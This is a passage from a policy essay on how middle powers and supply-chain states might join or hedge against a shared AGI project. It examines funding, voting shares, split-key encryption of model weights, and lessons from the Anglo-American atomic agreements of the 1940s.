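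The EU's gigafactories are the largest relevant plan. ECFR puts the investment at €20 billion, and Abecassis and colleagues expect five sites with at least 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027. €20 billion may not be enough for those 500,000 chips. Juijn and colleagues budgeted €24.5 billion for the hardware and buildings a European institution would need to run 200,000 GB200 units, each with two processors. At those prices, €20 billion would pay for about 163,000 units, or 327,000 processors. Cheaper chips or extra private money could make up the difference.

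Each of the five sites would get €4 billion, less than half of the $10.8 billion that Abecassis and colleagues project for the leading cluster of 2027. Together, the sites could still support a serious programme if they worked on the same model, but they will also have other users. The €20 billion total is about 3% of what four American companies planned to spend on capital projects in 2026 alone.

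Other joint efforts are further from a shared frontier programme. France and Germany announced a Frontier AI Initiative in November 2025 to raise public and private money and enlist 30 leading researchers. Canada's entry into EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership, in October 2026 is close to what ECFR wants, because it connects a middle power outside Europe to European supercomputers. Canada and Germany have both supported LawZero, the non-profit laboratory that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer AI.

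The merger of Cohere and Aleph Alpha, which gives the Canadian government a stake, is closer to the model in *Airbus for AI* than to the blueprint's. It combines companies that already have customers, and a government can share in the profits without running the laboratory. But the merged company is still a small developer. Even Mistral, the leading French company, was seeking investment in June at a valuation of about $23 billion, roughly a fortieth of Anthropic's.

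These ventures let governments practise sharing machines, money and ownership, which could make a larger agreement quicker to negotiate. They also give each government something useful even if that agreement never comes. None of them commits a group of governments to fund a series of frontier training runs.

### What would supply-chain states trade?

MacAskill's plan would give the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea founding seats because of their place in the chip supply chain. Each would receive equity, votes, a share of the project's data centres and part of the encrypted model. A middle-power coalition would also want these countries as members, because a threat to withhold Dutch chipmaking machines or German optics could discourage the United States from cutting off the coalition's chip supply.

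These states would have to stop selling to some customers in return for a founding seat. A firm that makes €10 billion a year in profit, a fifth of it from countries that the project excludes, would lose €2 billion a year. An average founder's 1.9% stake would earn that much only if the project made about €107 billion a year, and the founder would also have to pay for the stake.

The firm would lose fewer sales during a shortage, because it could sell the same machines to members. It would lose more once supply caught up with demand, so a state that signed during a boom might regret it. The government would get the seat while the firm's shareholders and workers bore the lost sales, so it would probably have to compensate them or insist on purchase guarantees before it signed.

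A supply-chain state has the most bargaining power before the project has installed the machines it needs. If AGI later helped other countries copy those machines, the state could lose its place in the market, but it would keep any equity it held in the project. A state that expects AGI soon could therefore be sensible to give up some sales now for a permanent stake, while one that expects slow progress has more reason to keep selling to everyone.

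These states can also bargain with the United States outside any project. Japan and South Korea rely on it for defence, which makes an American-led project more attractive to them and joining a rival coalition riskier.

China would gain more from the right to buy chips than most members would, since Washington currently restricts its access to the best ones. In exchange, China would have to give up most frontier training outside the project, and it could own at most the 23% set aside for later members. The offer will also lose value if Chinese firms learn to make comparable chips. Washington would worry that, if China left, it could not take back the chips already sold.

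### Could a bilateral deal do the same job?

Britain's experience in 2026 is a good test of bilateral access because Britain had expertise to offer. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) is among the best in the world at testing new models for dangers, and American developers had often given it early access to their models, including OpenAI's Astra. But in September Anthropic did not let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, and gave initial access only to vetted American organisations. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* reports that this alarmed British national security officials.

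The White House asked American companies in late September to stop giving Britain's AISI their models, on the grounds that the United States should check them first. It had reversed the decision by 12 October, according to Коммерсантъ's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which cites The Telegraph. So an ally with useful expertise could regain access within weeks, but it could not prevent the interruption. The access was for safety testing, which benefits the American companies, and Washington might be slower to restore a commercial service that mainly helped British firms.

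A bilateral deal costs little and lets a government keep its options open. It suits a state that expects short interruptions and can tolerate them, but is a poor fit for one whose power grid or army would depend on the model.

### How good is an open-weight fallback?

No foreign government can switch off an open-weight model that a state has already downloaded, and the state can keep one as a backup in case a better closed model becomes unavailable. The Fable dispute provided a little evidence for this approach, because Kimi K2.7, from China's Moonshot AI, was among the models that found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. But these were simple flaws, and Anthropic claims Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting harder ones.

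How much a country loses by using an older model depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose the value of the best model to a country grows by 5% a month. A model three months behind is then worth 14% less than the best one, and a model six months behind 25% less. If value grows by 20% a month, the losses are 42% and 67%. These growth rates are invented, but they show why people who expect an intelligence explosion won't accept a lag that a business today would hardly notice.

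Abecassis and colleagues agree that open models, or quickly copying the leaders, may be adequate for many commercial uses. Besides expecting security agencies to stop the release of dangerous models, and AI research by AI to widen the gap, they make several objections to relying on either strategy:

- Licences can forbid important uses. Meta's Llama licence rules out most military applications, for example.
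- High training costs favour a few large developers, and the sums that investors have committed suggest that they expect the leaders to keep a durable advantage.
- Leaders earn money from their advances and can spend it on the next model, while a follower has to keep subsidising its own developers.
- A country that uses weaker models becomes less efficient throughout its economy.

The objection about licences is the easiest to answer, because a government can choose a model with more generous terms. The security objection has become stronger for American models since June. If Washington restricts a closed model because someone bypassed its safeguards, it is unlikely to welcome the publication of an equally capable model whose safeguards anyone could remove. But Washington cannot stop a Chinese developer from publishing one, so a middle power might have a good fallback that depended on decisions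 in Beijing.

The economic objections also apply to the partnership. It would start behind the leaders, need continuing subsidies and compete with companies that already earn money from customers. If it ended up six months behind the frontier, its members would have paid tens of billions for a model about as good as one they could download. They could, however, count on a successor model and influence how it was built. That could be worth the money for defence and essential public services, but it wouldn't be for most offices.

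### Buying shares instead of a seat

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a way for foreigners to benefit from AGI without a joint government project. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he suggests leaving development to one or more companies regulated by governments and owned by shareholders from many countries. He would also strengthen corporate governance and reduce the risk that a government seizes foreign investors' shares. He argues that this would be more practical than copying CERN or Intelsat, especially if AGI arrives soon, because companies and stock markets already exist.

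Many governments could afford a stake in an AI company. Semafor's comparison with Mistral puts Anthropic's value at roughly $920 billion, so a 1% stake would cost about $9 billion. A government could buy less, spread its money over several companies, or sell if it changed its mind. It would not have to stop its own companies from training models. A founder of Intelsat for AGI would have none of this flexibility. If MacAskill's forecast is right, a founder's average share of a single training run could cost $63 billion.

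Shares would replace some of the income that a country might lose to automation, but they would not secure its access to the models. The June order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, so it would probably not have exempted foreign shareholders. A 1% owner would also have little influence over safety or deployment. Shares therefore suit a state that mainly fears missing out on the profits. They would be worth most if American companies came to dominate the world economy, but the US government would then have the most to gain by taxing or seizing foreign holdings.

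## Can a member rely on what it was promised?

Most members of a shared AGI project would contribute money, researchers and chips while it was building the model, but would get little access, income or influence in return until the model worked. By then the leading state might no longer need them. It could offer worse terms or keep the model for itself, and members could not recover what they had spent.

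The earlier test for joining can include this risk. Suppose a state pays 2 at the start and gives up an outside option worth 3. If the project keeps its promise, the state gets a benefit worth 10, and otherwise it gets nothing. If p is the chance that the project keeps its promise, joining pays only if

10p − 2 > 3,

which means that p has to be above 50%. If the outside option were worth 6, p would have to be above 80%. A state with good alternatives should therefore insist on a more reliable promise.

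The leading state may have less reason to keep its promises once the model is finished. Suppose that breaking a promise would save the leader 4 but drive its partners away. At the start, the partners still have contributions worth 6 to make, so the leader would lose more than it saved. When the model is finished, their remaining contributions may be worth only 1. The leader then has a reason to keep its promise only if breaking it would also lose the leader at least 3 elsewhere, for example in trade or alliances.

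### The wartime atomic agreements

The closest historical case is the atomic bomb, because Britain and the United States shared both scientists and raw materials. In 1941, when British research was ahead, Roosevelt proposed that the two countries coordinate their work or even do it jointly. Churchill took two months to reply, the programmes stayed separate, and the American one soon overtook the British. In July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of Britain's atomic work, warned Churchill that Britain would soon have little to contribute to a merger. By the end of the year Roosevelt had agreed to restrict what his officials shared. Britain stopped sending scientists, and the Americans then stopped sharing altogether.

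British officials estimated that if Britain continued alone, a plant to separate uranium could cost up to £50 million to build and the whole effort would need about 20,000 workers. It would probably produce a bomb too late for the war in Europe. Because this alternative was so poor, Britain accepted terms that favoured the United States.

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) on 19 August. It gave Britain one strong right, since neither country could use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work and allocate scarce materials. Scientists working on the same part of the research would exchange information fully. But the partners would share information about designing and running large plants only if it helped to finish the project quickly. Churchill also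 let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain would get after the war, because the United States was bearing most of the expense.

Britain gave up hope of building its own bomb during the war and sent many of its best physicists to America. James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, led the British mission, and four of its members became group leaders at the Los Alamos laboratory.

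In June 1944 the partners set up the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium together. By December 1945 its member countries controlled 97% of the output of the countries then producing uranium, according to *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* (Groves, 1945). Britain and Canada together matched the American contribution to the Trust, but the Combined Policy Committee allocated all the uranium the Trust received during the war to the United States. In the State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee*, the British members recalled pointing out that this left their country with no reserve.

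Britain also got a promise about peacetime. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park that full collaboration, for both military and commercial uses, would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". Very few American officials knew of the document, and Congress did not. Someone misfiled the American copy, and the Americans could not find it when a British official raised the agreement in June 1945.

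### How the sharing ended

The two leaders who had made the Hyde Park promise were out of office before Japan surrendered. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and Churchill lost an election in July. In November their successors, Harry Truman and Clement Attlee, signed a short memorandum with Canada's prime minister, Mackenzie King, calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. They soon found they disagreed about what it meant.

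Attlee thought the November 1945 memorandum entitled Britain to the information it needed to build its own plants. He argued that Britain had helped the American project because it believed the Americans would freely share what they learned. Truman replied in April 1946 that the Quebec Agreement had never obliged the United States to help with plants after the war. In *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an extract from his memoirs, Truman recalled that he would not have signed the memorandum if anyone had told him it created such a duty.

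The Americans had some real reasons for their position. The Quebec Agreement was much vaguer about plants than about science, and its stated aim was to finish the bomb during the war. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, by the State Department official Arneson, lists other concerns. The three governments had just asked the United Nations to control atomic energy, and a new agreement might have to be made public under the UN Charter, which could disrupt those talks. American officials also doubted that it was wise to help build plutonium reactors in a country as exposed to attack as Britain. Sharing became harder still when Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, was exposed as a Soviet spy.

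Britain could not count on Canada, its other partner, to take its side. The Canadian member of the committee supported the Americans on the question of the UN Charter. Attlee had urged King to take a strong position on the meaning of the memorandum, according to Acheson (1946), *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*.

Congress then made the argument about wording largely irrelevant by passing the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act, which stopped most technical sharing, even with allies. Truman signed it on 1 August 1946. British scientists lost access to papers they had written. When Britain's foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, complained in 1947 that the United States had not observed the Quebec and Hyde Park agreements, the American ambassador answered that legislation bound his government (Douglas (1947), in *The Ambassador in the United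 Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State*).

### Why the uranium deal lasted longer

Cooperation on uranium continued because the United States still needed the ore. Attlee complained that the Americans were happy to cooperate on raw materials, which benefited them, but much less willing when Britain would benefit. In July 1946 the partners agreed to divide new ore equally. Britain's small programme could not use its half, so ore piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short.

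This gave Britain something to bargain with, and Washington reopened negotiations in late 1947. The resulting agreement of January 1948, the *modus vivendi*, gave the United States most of the available ore. Britain got information in nine areas, though Arneson acknowledged that the Americans shared less in practice than the British wanted.

Britain also lost its right to refuse consent to American use of the bomb after Congress learned of that right. It had disturbed senators, and ending it was one of Washington's main aims in the talks, according to a State Department record of a later meeting.

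Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb, and tested one in October 1952. Its scientists' wartime experience helped greatly, but left gaps in their knowledge, for example about working with plutonium metal. In November 1957 Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb design. Congress amended the McMahon Act in 1958, and that July the two governments signed an agreement to share nuclear materials, technology and information.

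So sharing with Britain resumed 12 years after the act ended it, once Britain needed less help. The knowledge its scientists carried home and its control over ore proved more dependable than the written promises. A member of an AGI project might not have 12 years to recover. If the leading state's AI was improving rapidly, a member that lost access for two years could fall too far behind to build its own model, and the leader might no longer need its chips or machines.

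But AGI has an advantage over the bomb for junior partners, because a member could keep a copy of a finished model. Britain could not take home an American plutonium plant. MacAskill proposes safeguards that use this kind of control and are meant to prevent the leading state from taking everything.

### Data centres, switches and split weights

Putting half of the project's compute in founding countries other than the United States, as MacAskill proposes in his note for Forethought, would limit what the United States could seize, but the half on American soil would still be very large. If the project's training run was 3 times as large as the one the United States would otherwise have carried out, half of the compute could support a run 1.5 times as large as that one, and if it was 10 times as large, half could support a run 5 times as large. American companies would also have data centres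 outside the project.

The foreign half protects members only if they can run the model on it. They would need a usable copy, engineers who knew how to operate it and, within a few years, replacement chips. A data centre in Canada that relied on American staff and software would give Canada little independence.

MacAskill does not describe how the founders' shutdown switches would work. If a switch sent the chips a stop signal, whoever controlled the building could try to block it. A safer design would have the chips stop unless they regularly received permission from the founders. Then cutting the connection would shut the centre down, but so would an ordinary network failure or a political dispute.

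Members would also have to use a switch before anyone took a copy of the model elsewhere, because stopping a data centre doesn't delete copies held outside it. They might hesitate, since shutting the project down would cut off their own access and income. For the same reason, others might not believe a government that threatened to do so over a minor breach. The switches would deter an obvious seizure better than a gradual reduction in what members received.

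The third safeguard, splitting the encrypted model, addresses copying. The founders could split it by dividing the decryption key among themselves. A simple version has three members, any two of whom can recover the key. Suppose the key is 7. The project picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each member one of the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Two members can draw the line through their points and find the 7. One member alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use the same principle with huge numbers and slightly different arithmetic. For nine founders with a threshold of six, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine.

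With that threshold, the United States would need five other founders to decrypt the model. Any four founders could keep the model locked by refusing, even if the other five urgently needed it. The eight other founders could also decrypt it without the United States, which the US government might find hard to accept.

The split key protects a model in storage much better than a model in use. A chip normally has to work with decrypted weights, the numbers that make up the model, so someone who controls the data centre may be able to copy them while the model is running. The weights also change constantly during training, when the developers need access to them. Special hardware can keep data encrypted outside the processor, but members would then have to trust the company that designed it, which would probably be American. Anyone who copied the decrypted weights could run the model without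 the other founders' parts of the key.

Encryption also doesn't protect the knowledge of how to train the model. If the engineers and enough compute are in the United States, the government could have the company train another one. That would take time and money, so the split key could still delay a seizure, but it could not prevent one permanently.

### Paying in stages

A member can also reduce its risk by paying as it receives what it was promised. Suppose the state in the example at the start of this section pays 1 now and the other 1 only when it gets the benefit. It gains 8 if the promise is kept and loses 1 if not, so joining is worthwhile if p is above 44% instead of 50%. If the state paid nothing until delivery, p would still have to be above 37.5%, because the state gives up an outside option worth 3 by joining.

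Getting some of the benefit early makes a bigger difference. Suppose the state still pays 2 at the start but is certain to receive 4 of the 10 while the project is under way. The condition becomes 4 + 6p − 2 > 3, which requires only a 17% chance that the promise of the remaining 6 is kept. Early benefits could include using each intermediate model, training engineers inside the project or receiving chips every year. Britain gained in this way from the scientists it sent to Los Alamos, although afterwards it received much less than it had expected.

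Paying in stages gives a member leverage only while the project needs the next payment. On the terms calculated earlier, the eight smaller founders would together supply about 17% of the money. The United States could probably replace that, especially if the first models were already earning income. A supply-chain state could get more leverage by delivering chipmaking machines in stages and keeping control of spare parts and servicing. But a project that already had enough chips to finish building AGI might not need the next delivery.

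Later members would buy their equity in stages, and before investing they could look at how the project had treated existing members. The founders would have no such record, so they have the most reason to insist on early benefits.

The draft treaty's timetable makes the founders' position worse. Its temporary arrangements would be replaced by permanent ones no more than five years after AGI arrives, or in 2045 if that is sooner. Forethought's history recounts that the United States kept a similar promise to renegotiate Intelsat's terms, but by then Europe's improving technology had strengthened Europe's bargaining position. After AGI, the founders could be negotiating when the leading state needed them least. They would be safer if the treaty fixed their main rights at the start or required a renegotiation before the project trained a model likely to be AGI.

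### Committing resources in advance

Under Leicht's plan for a coalition without the United States, members would commit most of their resources at the start, rather than pay in stages, so that Washington could not easily buy them off one at a time.

A deposit could help keep a member in the coalition. Suppose staying is worth 3 to the member, and the United States offers it a deal worth 5 to leave. The member would accept, but if leaving also meant forfeiting a deposit of 3, the offer would be worth only 2 and it would stay. An offer worth 7 would still persuade it to leave, so the deposit has to be large compared with what the United States could offer.

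Money is easier to commit than researchers or data centres. Governments could transfer it to a fund that the project owned. They could not stop researchers from resigning, and a government could seize a data centre on its own territory even after promising others the use of it. But parliaments may refuse to pay for several years in advance, or agree to and then reverse the decision after an election.

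Irrevocable commitments also expose members to the timing problem, because a government that has handed over its whole contribution can't withhold the next payment if the project treats it badly. That risk may be acceptable in a coalition of roughly equal members, where no single state can easily take the model. In an American-led project, irrevocable commitments would remove one of the smaller founders' few sources of leverage.

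### Who controls the two-thirds vote?

Even a member that trusted the technology would need to know who could change the rules. The draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions. With 52% of the equity, the United States could hold a much larger share of the votes, because companies would hold equity without votes. It might then be able to make major decisions alone.

If companies bought the whole 23% reserved for later members, the other 77% would carry all the votes. The United States would then have 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5%, slightly more than two-thirds. This assumes that countries in good standing could vote with the 10% reserved for them, which MacAskill's note leaves unclear. The table shows the American share of the votes in both cases.

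| Share of the equity that other governments buy | If countries in good standing vote | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| None (companies buy all 23%) | 67.5% | 77.6% |
| 1% | 66.7% | 76.5% |
| 11.5% (half of the 23%) | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| 23% | 52.0% | 57.8% |

If countries in good standing could vote, other governments would have to buy just over 1% of the equity to bring the United States below two-thirds of the vote. At the founders' price, that would cost about $11 billion if the project spent $1 trillion. If those countries could not vote, other governments would have to buy the 11% calculated earlier, which would cost over $120 billion.

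The United States might be able to stop other governments from buying enough equity to end its control. The treaty treats excluding a willing investor as a major decision, so the United States could turn those governments away while it still had two-thirds of the votes. It could also encourage American companies to buy the equity instead. With the same two-thirds, it could decide alone that a country was no longer in good standing, or that a private company should receive the rights to the project's technology.

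MacAskill's summary requires the founders' consent, which would prevent all this, but his draft treaty omits it. The omission may be an oversight, since he describes the note as work in progress, but a government should not sign without that condition. Amending the treaty is a major decision, so under the draft's voting rule the United States could abolish any safeguard, including the requirement to put half the compute abroad.

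If the treaty did require founders' consent, Washington would need five of the other eight, so any four of them could block it. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could do so if they stayed together. If Washington won over one of them and kept the support of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, it would have the five it needed.

Consent protects members against a decision they oppose, but they can't use it to make the project punish the United States for breaking the treaty. Enforcement is also a major decision that needs a two-thirds vote, which the United States could always block with its 52% of the equity. The other founders would have to respond outside the project, for example by stopping deliveries of chipmaking machines.

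### When members break their promises

Smaller members can be unreliable too. During the war Britain secretly promised the physicist Hans von Halban that it would share nuclear information with France in return for use of French patents. When the Americans learned of this in 1944, they and the Canadians objected that it broke the Quebec Agreement's rule against telling third parties. Britain then broke its promise to the French. An AGI project could face similar conflicts if a founder had already promised access or data to other countries. Germany and the Netherlands, for example, would have obligations to the rest of the EU.

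A member could also leave because Washington offered it something better. In an American-led project, such offers could divide the founders without anyone formally leaving. For example, the United States could offer Japan or South Korea more military support in return for help decrypting the model. Some founders could agree in advance to vote together on certain questions, but each would still be tempted by a good enough offer.

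Elections are another risk, because all nine proposed founders are democracies and a new government may dislike an expensive project that its opponents started. If each founder independently had a 10% chance of electing a government that withdraws from the project within five years, the chance that all nine stay would be only about 39%. The project could survive the loss of most small founders, but it would be in serious trouble if the United States or the country that made its machines left. The draft treaty has no clause on withdrawal, so it doesn't settle whether a departing member would keep its equity, its part of the key or the data centres on its territory.

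A promise should also survive a change of government better if the legislature approves it. In December 1945, American officials planned to replace the Quebec Agreement with an executive agreement, according to committee minutes published by the State Department. The *modus vivendi* of 1948 was also an informal, temporary arrangement that did not need the Senate's approval, according to the department's briefing notes (State Department). Executive agreements are quicker to make, but a Congress that has no part in an agreement has less reason to respect it. Formal approval would make it harder for legislators to break an AGI treaty unknowingly, as Congress broke the Hyde Park promise in 1946. It would not make the treaty permanent, because American courts will follow a later law even if it conflicts with an earlier treaty.

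Finally, a state may promise something that only a company can deliver. When the wartime partners wanted uranium from the Belgian Congo, they got a commitment from Belgium's government to control the ore, and the Trust also signed a contract with the company that represented the mine's owner (State Department). An AGI project could similarly back the treaty's chip commitments with contracts with ASML or Nvidia. The contracts would need to specify compensation for late or missing deliveries, since a government can stop exports by law much more easily than it can make a firm produce more.

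The company that develops the AI would be harder to control. It would know how to build the model, and its best engineers could resign and start or join a competitor. The project could own the technology and ban rival training runs, but members would depend on the United States to enforce those rules against an American company. Members could reduce that dependence by placing their own engineers in the development team from the start and by requiring the company to hand over working copies of its training code at each stage.
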